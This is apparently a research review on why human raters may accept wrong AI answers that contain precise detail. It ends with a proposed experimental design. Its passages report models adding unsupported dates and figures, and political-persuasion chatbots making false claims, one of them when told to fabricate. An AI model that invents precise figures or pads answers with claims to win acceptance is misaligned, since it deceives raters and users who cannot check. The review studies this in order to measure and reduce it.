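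The models often gave more detail than they could support. Ministral 3 3B, a small model, got 38% of dates right, but 75% were right when the researchers cut its answers down to the year. So in more than a third of cases, the model had the right year but added a day or month that the reference data did not support. The same cut raised Qwen3.5-9B from 61% to 84% and Gemma 4 31B from 50% to 83%. The scoring is a little harsh, because a full date counts as wrong if the reference database records only the year, and some of the extra details may be true. But if a model gives an exact day of birth for someone born in antiquity, it has probably made up the day.

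These results show that unsupported precision was common. The models frequently gave a more exact date when they knew only the year, whereas a person would normally give just the year. The results do not include the two rates in the calculation, which would require comparing how often each model was exact when it knew the full date and when it did not.

Asking the models to be more careful helped little. A prompt asking for the most specific reliable answer, or a less specific one where details were uncertain, did not change the accuracy of the smallest model's dates and raised Ministral's by only one percentage point. Gemma, the largest of the four, improved from 50% to 57%.

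Training worked better. Ellinger and Groh put each question to a model 20 times and found the most specific answer on which at least 16 replies agreed. If the replies gave different days in 1879, that answer was "1879". If they agreed on nothing, it was "I don't know". They then trained the model to give that answer directly. Accuracy on dates rose to 70% for Ministral and 63% for Gemma. Cutting every answer to the year would have achieved higher accuracy, but training kept more detail where the model had been consistent.

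On three further sets of questions, all four trained models were also more likely to give a coarser answer than before when the original model had been unsure than when it had been confident. By one measure, the odds were 11 times as high when the original model had been unsure for Qwen on one set, but only 1.3 times as high for the smallest model on another. Raters would have better reason to give credit for exactness with models trained this way, because the model would more often have grounds for the detail it gave.

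This evidence is limited because agreement among a model's replies shows only that the model is consistent, and it can be consistently wrong. Training also sometimes made answers worse. On one set of questions, the original Gemma model's answer beat the trained model's in 1,103 comparisons. In 916 of those, the trained model had given a wrong answer where the original had declined to answer. All four models are also far smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots, and they were answering from memory. Larger models that search the web may have better grounds for their figures, or they may have grounds for more of them but state the rest just as precisely.

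### Claims a rater can check

The second argument for trusting detail is that a specific claim rules out more, which makes it easier to test and refute. This argument doesn't depend on what the source knows. Anyone who looks up how much steel expands can find out in a minute that "483 mm" is wrong, but can't refute "the bridge lengthens noticeably" that way. Raters who favoured vague answers because they contain fewer mistakes would be favouring answers that are hard to refute.

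A precise claim also makes the speaker look worse if it is found to be wrong, which is part of why people hesitate to invent figures. Yaniv and Foster measure an error relative to the claimed precision by dividing the distance between the truth and the middle of a range by the range's width. The United Nations had 159 members in 1987, so a guess of 120 to 140 missed by about one and a half times the range's width, while a guess of 130 to 132 missed by 14 times its width. The second error looks far worse, although the middles of the two ranges were almost equally far from the truth.

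However, Yaniv and Foster also point out that a listener appreciates an informative answer on hearing it but can punish an inaccurate one only after finding out the truth. Many raters never find out, so they can reward a model for an exact answer without ever penalizing it for being wrong. The argument from checkability then gives the rater a reason to check the answer but not to trust it.

An exact error is easier to refute than a vague one, but that helps only if enough raters check it. Suppose, as before, that 30% accept the wrong answer "about half a metre" and 45% accept "483 mm" when nobody checks either. Suppose also that the exact figure prompts some raters to do the calculation, and that all of them reject it. If one rater in three does so, acceptance of "483 mm" falls from 45% to 30%, the same as for the vaguer answer. If fewer do, raters still accept the exact error more often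 than the vague one. An experiment would have to test whether raters check when they can, but those who lack the time or sources to check can't benefit from a figure being easier to refute.

The argument also overstates how much detail helps raters check an answer. The calculation that refutes "483 mm" refutes "about half a metre" just as well. And some specific claims are very hard to check. A rater can easily look up when the Forth Bridge opened, but if a model cites the average joint gap in an invented survey of 312 bridges, a rater who searches and finds nothing may just assume the survey is obscure.

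### When a vague answer is no use

Even a rater who knows that detail is a poor sign of accuracy may want it because it is useful. For example, an engineer can't order an expansion joint, the part that takes up a bridge's movement, knowing only that the bridge will move "a few centimetres".

Yaniv and Foster found that people hold this preference even when they know the truth. They gave respondents two estimates of the number of UN members, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and told them that the correct figure was 159. Ninety per cent preferred the narrow range, although only the wide one contained the answer. They may have thought that a slightly wrong estimate is more useful than one that gives almost no information. The middle of the narrow range was also slightly closer to the truth, 14 members away instead of 16, so some may have preferred it for that reason.

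Preferring a narrow range is reasonable when the rater's task is to choose the more helpful answer, but it is not a reason to mark that range correct. A rater who is asked whether an answer is true, and passes "483 mm" because an exact figure would be useful, is judging usefulness instead of truth.

Ellinger and Groh's scoring shows when extra detail is worth the risk. A right answer scores more the further it narrows down a span of 1,000 years: about 0.18 for the right century, 0.54 for the right year and 1 for the right day. A wrong answer scores −1, and no answer scores 0. When the researchers cut the smallest model's dates to the century, 87% of them were right, but its average score was only 0.03 because a right century scores so little.

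On this scale, a full date that is right with probability p scores 2p − 1 on average, so a model that is certain of the year raises its average score by giving the full date only if that date is more than 77% likely to be right. If wrong dates scored 0 instead of −1, 54% would be enough. The right penalty depends on what the answer is for, since a wrong birthday in a pub quiz matters less than a wrong measurement in a bridge design. With the penalty that Ellinger and Groh chose, Ministral's original dates scored −0.24 on average, and the same dates scored 0.15 after the researchers cut them to the year.

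## The case that length, number of claims, tone or citations explain the effect

Other features of a detailed answer may explain the effect that the argument so far has attributed to detail itself. A full answer to the bridge question might give the expansion in millimetres, the expansion rate of steel, a real bridge for comparison and a link to an engineering handbook. Raters who accept that answer more readily than "about half a metre" may be responding to its length, number of claims, tone or citation.

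If length, tone, citations or the number of claims explains the effect, changing detail alone should make no difference. Raters should accept a wrong answer equally often when a researcher replaces a vague measurement with "483 mm" and keeps those four features the same. Each explanation also predicts a different way to raise acceptance. If raters respond to length, padding the vague answer with empty sentences should help. If they respond to tone, they should accept "it must be half a metre" more often than "possibly 483 mm". If they respond to citations, adding a link should help, and if they respond to the number of claims, adding a few general statements about steel should help.

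### Length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read answers and explanations from OpenAI and Google models and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects from high-school to professional level, and others were trivia. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right.

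For 179 of these people, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations of three lengths with three degrees of expressed certainty, in all nine combinations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, the extra length could hardly have improved accuracy, because the model chose its answer before explaining it. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read unmodified explanations, so extra confidence was likely to make their estimates worse.

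However, the prompts set only the length and degree of certainty of the explanations, so the longer ones could also contain more figures, names and steps of reasoning. The result therefore fits the view that detail sways people almost as well as it fits the view that length does. To separate the two, a study would need to lengthen explanations with padding that contains no specific details.

Length probably matters, and some leaderboards correct for it statistically, but it can't explain every case where people favour specific answers. In Pedersen's study, politicians gained from using numbers even though the debates were almost equal in length.

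### Tone

The best-known evidence on tone comes from models far weaker than today's, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models including Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if they did not know the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. In other instructions, they asked for simple words or technical language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, a second scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the answers were.

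The researchers also marked errors themselves, in 300 examples for each type of error, to estimate how many there really were. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors whatever the tone, but missed more in assertive answers. They also reported factual errors more often in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones.

The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to contain fewer factual claims, which is probably why they contained fewer errors. Crowdworkers may have marked them down for sounding unsure or for saying little. The cautious instruction raised the share of requests that models refused from 3.5% to 24%, but Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison and found that including them made little difference.

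Another part of the study suggests how tone might affect judgements of accuracy. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although its facts were no worse. Their low opinion of the answer seems to have led them to find more errors. An unsure tone could have the same effect, and a confident tone could lead raters to overlook errors.

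Technical language did not have this effect. Crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors hardly varied with how complex the writing was, even though the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex answers. This is weak evidence against the idea that raters credit anything that looks expert. Quality scores did correlate with complexity, at 0.53, and with assertiveness, at 0.68. But we can't tell from these correlations whether an assertive tone raised the scores or whether crowdworkers perceived better answers as more assertive.

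Steyvers and colleagues separate tone from length better because they combined every length with every degree of certainty. People's confidence in the answers varied with both. Tone can be a useful guide to accuracy if it reflects the model's internal confidence. When the researchers matched the wording to that confidence, so that low-confidence answers sounded unsure, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

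Raters who prefer "483 mm" to "about half a metre" may be reacting to the word "about", so tone could explain the apparent effect of detail. But an exact figure can itself sound confident, as it did to Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues' volunteers. In that case detail would persuade through tone, and an experiment that removed all the extra confidence from the specific answer would also remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

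### Citations

A researcher can add citations to an answer without changing any of its sentences. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each, on anything they liked. The researchers cut the replies to three sentences at most and showed them with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small numeral that revealed a web address when the reader hovered over it. Some people saw citations to pages that a search engine had found for the reply, while others saw citations to pages from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

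Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could easily be chance. A citation numeral adds almost no length and no figures or factual claims, so it is hard to attribute the increase over uncited answers to any of these. But the researchers did not vary whether the answers were right. People might have given the extra trust mostly to correct answers, so the experiment can't show that citations raise the false acceptance rate.

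Readers looked at the citations' addresses in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about one in ten, and they trusted those answers less. Ding and colleagues think that people check when they already have doubts, so checking may not have caused the lower trust. After someone had checked a random citation, their trust in the next few answers did not noticeably fall.

The evidence that even random citations raise trust is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the main analysis, a citation added 0.39 points to trust and randomness subtracted 0.27, so answers with random citations scored only about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. The researchers report no test of that small difference. In their one direct comparison, answers whose random citations readers had checked averaged 7.55, no better than answers without citations.

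Even the 0.27-point penalty is puzzling, because a reader who never looked at the address could not have known that the citation was random. If the whole penalty came from the one answer in ten that people checked, checking must have lowered those answers' ratings by about 2.7 points on average. The checked answers with random citations were not rated nearly that low. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got valid ones. The analysis also treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

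Citations could plausibly explain the effect where detailed answers come with links and vague ones don't, but they can't explain a preference for "483 mm" when neither answer cites anything. Citations also overlap with detail when an answer includes a description of its source in the text. For example, "a 2019 survey of 312 bridges" contains a date and a quantity whether or not the survey exists.

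### Number of claims

The largest relevant studies are about political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, in which models tried to persuade participants of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. One told it only to be as persuasive as possible, while others told it to use stories, moral values or facts and evidence. GPT-4o then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. On a sample of messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

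The basic prompt moved opinion by 8.3 points and the facts-and-evidence prompt by 10.6, or 27% more. Prompts that led models to make more claims also tended to persuade people more. Each additional claim corresponded to about 0.30 points of opinion change. The average correlation across prompts was 0.76, but the plausible range ran from very weak (0.05) to nearly perfect (0.99). In a separate analysis of all the conditions in the experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

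*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and averaged 294 words a reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 a conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

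That restriction cut words and claims together, so it can't show which of them mattered. In a statistical model that included both counts, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. Tone did not explain the AI models' advantage over human persuaders. The AI models used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for emphatic and hedging language did not shrink their lead.

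Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. We would expect this if listeners could not tell which claims were true. For example, if two persuaders each make 20 claims, and one gets 18 right and the other 12, they should persuade such listeners equally well. If we counted only accurate claims, we would predict that the first does better.

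Thirteen averages are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the gap between 89% and 75%, especially as most claims were accurate and the two counts largely rise together. But people's ratings of their conversation partners fit the same pattern. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

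### When models make more claims

In the 2025 experiments, prompting a model for more information made it more persuasive and less reliable. This can happen if people respond to the number of claims and not to their accuracy. An automated fact-checker with web access scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate.

| Model | Accurate claims, facts-and-evidence prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
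|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive. They also found that, after adjusting for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims did not persuade people more. The errors look like a by-product of making models produce many claims, some of them beyond the models' knowledge.

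Newer models may be able to make many claims without making many false ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the same prompt to a more recent OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, in conversations with 1,500 UK adults. It made 2.01 claims a message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, and the same fact-checking method rated 95.7% of its claims accurate. This was not a controlled comparison between models. The study used one model and one prompt, on 60 issues chosen because people had been relatively easy to persuade about them, and the fact-checker searched the web more than a year later.

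The same experiment shows that the number of claims alone does not determine how far opinions move. Before the conversation, one group saw the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion. The chatbot made about as many claims per message to this group as to people who saw no notice (2.04 against 2.00), but the group's opinions moved by 6.3 points instead of 12.6. Like the people in Zhang and Schwarz's study who distrusted the power company, they discounted what they read once they had a reason to distrust its source, which raters judging an answer about steel bridges rarely have.

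### Why persuasion is not acceptance

None of the people in these political studies had to decide whether a particular answer was correct. Someone's support for a policy can rise from 50 to 60 even if they doubt half of what the chatbot said, whereas a rater has to accept or reject the answer. Whether a government should adopt a policy also has no right answer, so the change in opinion can't be converted into a false acceptance rate. The size of the effect may also be different for raters, who often read only a single answer. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from it.

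The case that the number of claims causes the effect is also weaker than the sample sizes suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned prompts at random, but they did not assign the number of claims, which they counted afterwards. The facts-and-evidence prompt, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reproduce in full, also included instructions to cite studies and experts, use analogies, answer common misconceptions and present information "clearly and authoritatively". It could therefore have changed citations and tone along with the number of claims, and any of these might have helped persuade people.

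Even if claims are the cause, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several ways they could work. Each claim may add a little persuasion, more claims may be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The second explanation does not fit a rater judging a factual question, who has no favourite argument. Only the third resembles a rater accepting "483 mm" because it looks like the work of someone who knows.

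### Whether claims and details are the same thing

A model can make an answer more specific by sharpening a claim or by adding one. Changing "about half a metre" to "483 mm" sharpens a claim without adding another. Saying that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 adds a claim, along with a name and a date. If raters accept the sharpened answer more often, the number of claims can't be the reason. If adding a fact raises acceptance but sharpening a claim doesn't, the number of claims and the added detail are both possible reasons.

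The persuasion researchers counted only claims that someone could check, which makes the number of claims even harder to separate from their specificity. "The bridge will lengthen noticeably" might not count, while "the bridge will lengthen by 483 mm" counts as one claim. A model that replaced vague statements with exact ones would then score higher on claim density without making more statements. The two measures don't overlap completely, since "steel expands when it warms" is easy to check but contains no figure, name or date.

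The political studies can't show whether people responded to claim density or to specific detail, because the researchers did not separate general claims from specific ones. If ten general claims about steel impressed raters as much as ten that contained figures and names, claim density would be a real rival to specific detail as an explanation. If the general claims had little effect, claim density would mostly be another way of counting specific detail.

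## How to vary detail while holding accuracy fixed

To test whether raters accept "483 mm" when they would reject "about half a metre", a researcher has to show them answers that differ only in detail. With some care, the researcher can keep the length, tone and citations the same. Accuracy is harder to hold fixed, because making a claim more or less precise also changes what would make it true.

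### Why sharper claims are easier to get wrong

Suppose a model miscalculates how much a bridge lengthens, getting 52 mm instead of 48 mm. Its answer is wrong if it writes "52 mm" but right if it writes "a few centimetres". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) give a real case in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. In December 2023, they asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born, and its replies included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Each of these dates had the right year but the wrong day.

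A researcher can't just ask someone to make a model's answers more specific, because some of the right ones would become wrong. Making specific answers vaguer causes the opposite problem, since a wrong answer of "52 mm" can become "about 5 cm", which is true. Either way, a change in acceptance could come from the change in accuracy.

Yona and colleagues used a language model to give each of 12,452 questions a list of true answers, ordered from specific to general. Fiona Lewis, for example, was born in Westcliff-on-Sea, in Essex and in England. To vary the detail of a right answer, a researcher can take two answers from the same list and know that both are true. A wrong answer has to stay wrong when it is made vaguer. "Brighton" and "Sussex" are both wrong, but the still vaguer "England" is right. "Swansea" works better because its vaguer version, "Wales", is still wrong.

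Yona and colleagues checked 358 of their answers by hand, using three tests that a researcher could reuse. They checked whether each answer was true, whether it said more than anyone could guess from the question ("Earth" is a true but useless birthplace), and whether it was coarser than the answer before it. All the answers were true, but about 6% of cases failed the second test and 9% failed the third.

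### Four ways round the problem

One solution is to pair a false general claim with an equally false specific one. "About half a metre" and "483 mm" both put the expansion at roughly ten times its true value, so both are clearly false. But this works only for large errors, because stating a slightly wrong figure more generally can make it true, as when "52 mm" becomes "about 5 cm". Matched pairs can therefore show how raters handle large errors, but not small ones, which are probably harder to catch.

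To include answers that are slightly off, the researcher needs a tolerance, which is the largest error that still counts as right. If the true value is 48 mm, a tolerance of 10% accepts anything from 43.2 to 52.8 mm, including "52 mm". A tolerance of 5% accepts only 45.6 to 50.4 mm, so "52 mm" is wrong. The researcher should set the tolerance before seeing the ratings, because otherwise they could move answers between right and wrong until the result looked good. They should also tell the raters the tolerance, because an engineer who takes "52 mm" as a claim to the nearest millimetre has good reason to reject it.

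Another option is to keep the false claim the same and vary only the true figures around it. Both versions contain the same false sentence, that the bridge lengthens by about half a metre, so the central claim is equally wrong in both. One version adds that steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree. However, a rater can use that figure to calculate the true answer. It may make the error more credible to some raters and expose it to others, and these effects could cancel out. A safer addition is that steel expands about half as much as aluminium, which is true and relevant but doesn't let raters calculate the answer.

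Finally, the researcher can choose questions that raters know nothing about. Anyone with a rough idea of how much bridges expand will reject both "about half a metre" and "483 mm", so the extra detail can't affect their judgement. Few people know how much Invar expands. It is a nickel-iron alloy that expands only about a tenth as much as steel, so a 100-metre bridge made of it would lengthen by 4.8 mm when it warmed by 40 degrees. The wrong specific answer is then "48 mm" and the wrong general one is "a few centimetres", and both sound plausible.

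Researchers should measure prior knowledge rather than assume it is absent. In an experiment with 304 people, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*) used 120 factual claims that were not necessarily common knowledge. Participants still judged 63.3% of the claims correctly before seeing any AI response, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. It is better to measure prior knowledge in a separate group, because people who have just committed to a guess may judge the AI's answer by whether it matches their guess.

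### Five kinds of detail

Wu and colleagues crossed two levels of detail with three degrees of confidence. Their high-detail responses had at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while the low-detail ones had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. If people respond differently to the two levels, any of these differences could be the reason.

The low-detail responses could also contain the specific fact that the question asked for. One named Rio de Janeiro as the host of the 2016 Olympics and cited the Encyclopaedia Britannica. So the experiment mostly varied the support around an answer rather than the answer's precision. The AI was also right in every fact-checking trial, so the experiment could not measure a false acceptance rate.

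Research on automated judges also lumps different kinds of detail together. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) defines "concreteness bias" as giving more credit to answers with specific details, including authoritative sources, numbers and complex terminology.

A more informative experiment would add or change one kind of detail at a time. The table starts from the wrong answer "the bridge lengthens by about half a metre".

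| Kind of detail | Change to the answer | What higher acceptance would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive figure | Replace "about half a metre" with "483 mm" | Raters trust a precise answer more |
| True supporting figure | Add "Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree" | Sound evidence makes a false conclusion more credible |
| True but irrelevant figure | Add "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" | Credit for one fact carries over to another |
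| Invented figure | Add "In a survey of 312 bridges, the average joint gap was 520 mm" | Raters credit evidence they haven't checked |
| Source | Add a link to an engineering handbook | A citation persuades without adding content |

The decisive figure is the only detail in the table that makes an existing claim more precise. The others add new material to the answer, so each needs a control answer with an equally long addition that contains no specific detail.

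The invented figure also adds a falsehood of its own. Attached to the right answer, "48 mm", it makes the response partly false, and a rater who rejects the response for that reason hasn't made a mistake. The researcher should therefore tell raters to judge only whether the response answers the question correctly. The best comparison is a true figure of the same form, such as a result from a real survey. If raters accept the answer equally often with either figure, they are probably not distinguishing true evidence from false.

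### Leaving out a condition

Deleting a condition to vary completeness does not always make the precise and vague versions equally incomplete. Leaving out the 40-degree change, for example, does more harm to "48 mm" than to "a few centimetres", which remains roughly right for any change between 20 and 50 degrees (24 to 60 mm).

The solution is to omit a condition that both the vague and the precise answer depend on. A bridge can lengthen freely only if at least one end can move. If both ends are rigidly fixed, the steel pushes against its supports instead, and "a few centimetres" is as misleading as "48 millimetres". So the question can state the temperature change, and the answer can include or omit the condition about the ends. The table gives six answers to "How much will a 100-metre steel bridge lengthen when it warms by 40 °C?"

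| | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Right and complete | As long as one end is free to move, it will lengthen by a few centimetres. | As long as one end is free to move, it will lengthen by 48 millimetres. |
| Right but incomplete | As with many other structures of this general kind, it will lengthen by a few centimetres. | As with many other structures of this general kind, it will lengthen by 48 millimetres. |
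| Wrong | As long as one end is free to move, it will lengthen by tens of centimetres. | As long as one end is free to move, it will lengthen by 483 millimetres. |

A crossed design for detail, accuracy and completeness would have eight answers, including two that are both wrong and incomplete. Leaving those two out saves work and loses little, because a rater should reject a wrong answer whether or not it states its conditions.

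### Length, tone and truth

The incomplete answers in the table open with nine words of filler to match the length of the condition that the filler replaces. The filler also has to be plain. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people like explanations that attach an empty label to a phenomenon, so filler that calls the bridge's behaviour "the thermal response effect" could impress raters by itself.

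A detail that takes up a whole sentence can be replaced with an empty remark, such as "This is worth bearing in mind with bridges", which matches it in length, or with a general claim, such as "Steel expands when it warms", which also matches it in number of claims.

It also helps to put any added detail in its own sentence. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) tested whether irrelevant remarks about the brain make explanations in psychology more convincing, using good and bad explanations, each with and without such remarks. Earlier material by Weisberg and colleagues sometimes wove the remarks into the explanation, so Väth and colleagues moved them to a separate sentence to keep the rest of the wording the same.

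To keep the tone fixed, both versions should have the same hedges, or none. The table therefore uses "tens of centimetres" where earlier examples used "about half a metre". Wu and colleagues' middle level of confidence is a useful standard because it has neither hedges such as "might" nor assertive words such as "clearly".

Experts should then check every version without knowing which ones the researcher intended to be wrong. Park and colleagues edited or replaced their test cases until they all agreed that the right and wrong answers were objectively distinguishable. That is a good standard, though outside experts would be better judges than the people who wrote the answers. Experts should judge only correctness. In Weisberg and colleagues' research, neuroscientists found good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant remarks than without them, and an engineer might similarly dislike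 a correct answer that includes an irrelevant remark about the Forth Bridge.

### Checking the versions on other people

The researcher still needs evidence that ordinary readers notice the difference in detail but no other differences. Psychologists call this a manipulation check, and they often skip it. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* cites an analysis by Chester and Lasko of 348 experimental manipulations in social psychology. For 48% of them, the researchers offered no evidence that the manipulation worked, except that it looked right.

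Asking the raters themselves how specific each answer seemed could change their verdicts. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes research in which sadness lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, except when the researchers first asked how they felt. The question had apparently led people to connect their mood with its cause. A rater who has just scored an answer for specificity may likewise become wary of its figures, or guess what the study is about.

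A separate group of raters avoids this problem. They should rate the detailed versions as more specific, but no more fluent or confident. With only 20 raters, finding no significant difference in fluency is weak evidence that the versions are equally fluent. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, such as a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and recruit enough raters to rule out a larger one.

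Confidence is a partial exception, because an exact figure can sound confident by itself. If "483 millimetres" sounds more confident to readers than "tens of centimetres" when the surrounding words are identical, the researcher should keep the wording and report the difference.

People may rate one version of an answer as more specific just because it is longer. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) analysed sentences that people had rated for specificity, and found that the correlation between length and rating ranged from 0.45 for tweets to 0.68 for Yelp reviews. The paper's own automatic measure ranks terms by how finely they describe something, and it put answers to the same question in the right order in 89% of pairs. But it was trained on answers such as places and people, so it may not rank quantities as well.

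Piloting also saves money. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* had to exclude 68% of its sample for failing manipulation checks, and concluded that it should have run a small pilot on the final materials.

### When a model writes the versions

Writing hundreds of matched answers by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite them. The model tends to make changes they didn't ask for, such as correcting spelling, tidying the layout or adjusting the tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wordier answer in which a sentence about the benefits of exercise also gains a duration ("at least 30 minutes daily") and a mention of the hormone cortisol. An experiment on length that used this pair could not separate the effect of length from the effect of specific detail.

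Wu and colleagues' materials could have a related problem. They produced high-detail responses by giving the low-detail ones back to the model with extra facts, then had it rewrite both kinds to sound more or less confident. A neutral, low-detail response was therefore never rewritten, while a confident, high-detail one was rewritten twice. If each rewrite made the prose a little smoother, the most detailed responses would also be the smoothest.

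Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a way to remove such side effects. Their method compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, and never uses the original. If the original answer is specific, a model first makes it general and then makes the result specific again. The effect of detail on the rating is

rating(made general, then specific again) − rating(made general).

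If the original is general, the order is reversed:

rating(made specific) − rating(made specific, then general again).

The researcher averages these differences over all the answers. The model has processed both texts in each comparison, so changes it always makes, such as correcting typos, cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested this by estimating how starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score. The effect should be zero. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One review full of typos scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, gives the correct answer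 of zero. Over many reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, but the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works on average if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the rating adds to the effect of the detail. Both assumptions could fail here. A model might add a citation when it makes an answer more specific and remove one when it makes an answer more general, and that difference would not cancel. The effects may also not add when raters can only accept or reject, because an answer that 95% of them already accept has little room to gain.

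RATE also doesn't hold accuracy fixed. If a model turns "48 millimetres" into "a few centimetres" and then has to make that specific again without seeing the original, it might write "35 millimetres", which fits the general version but is false. Researchers should insert the decisive figures themselves and use RATE, if at all, for the surrounding prose.

Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people pairs of answers made with RATE, including pairs in which one answer was vaguer. But their instructions changed completeness as well as detail. The model had to make the vague version touch on a wider range of topics, then make the specific version by going deeper into the most relevant one. Someone who chooses the specific version may therefore prefer depth to breadth. Judging these pairs also took so much background knowledge that three of the researchers did it instead of the online workers they used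 elsewhere, so the results are little evidence of how non-experts would rate them.

Park and colleagues found it hard to get GPT-4 to write a wrong answer that had a particular bias and was difficult enough to catch. Asking for a type of error, such as omitting a necessary part, worked better. Newer models may do this more reliably, but an expert would still have to check the result.

### One version or several

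If each rater sees only one answer, they have little chance to guess that the study is about detail. But some people accept nearly everything and others almost nothing, so the researcher needs many raters to even out these differences. Showing each rater several versions solves this problem because the researcher can compare verdicts from the same person. Wu and colleagues did this to reduce the influence of people's prior beliefs and their trust in AI.

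A rater should never see two versions of the same answer, since "tens of centimetres" followed by "483 millimetres" would reveal the purpose. Väth and colleagues avoided this by having each person read about four psychological phenomena, each with a different combination of explanation quality (good or bad) and neuroscience (present or absent). They also balanced how often each phenomenon appeared in each combination and position. Even with this design, a rater who sees figures in only half the answers may notice the pattern, or judge the vague answers more harshly by comparison.

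In an earlier classroom experiment, Väth and colleagues showed each of 887 students one version of a single explanation. The irrelevant neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2, and barely changed the bad explanation's rating. In the online study, where people saw several versions, the irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. The number of versions each person saw may have contributed to this difference, but the online study also covered 18 phenomena instead of one and had a more varied group of people.

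Weisberg and colleagues used a compromise in two of their experiments. Each person saw both good and bad explanations, but either all of them included neuroscience or none did. A study of AI answers could similarly show each rater a mix of right and wrong answers that are either all general or all specific. The researcher can then calculate each rater's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and no rater sees both levels of detail.

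### A complete design

A researcher could write 40 questions with known answers on subjects that raters are unlikely to know, and set a tolerance for each. Fifty people who won't take part in the main experiment would then choose between the right and wrong general answers, such as "a few centimetres" and "tens of centimetres". The researcher would drop any question on which fewer than 18 or more than 32 choose correctly, because those people probably aren't just guessing. The steel bridge may well fail this test, in which case the Invar bridge could replace it.

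For each of 24 of the remaining questions, the researcher writes six versions of the answer following the table above, making 144 answers. Two experts per subject label each answer as right, incomplete or wrong without seeing the intended label, and the researcher rewrites or replaces any that they dispute. Another group then rates the answers for specificity, fluency or confidence, with each person rating only one quality.

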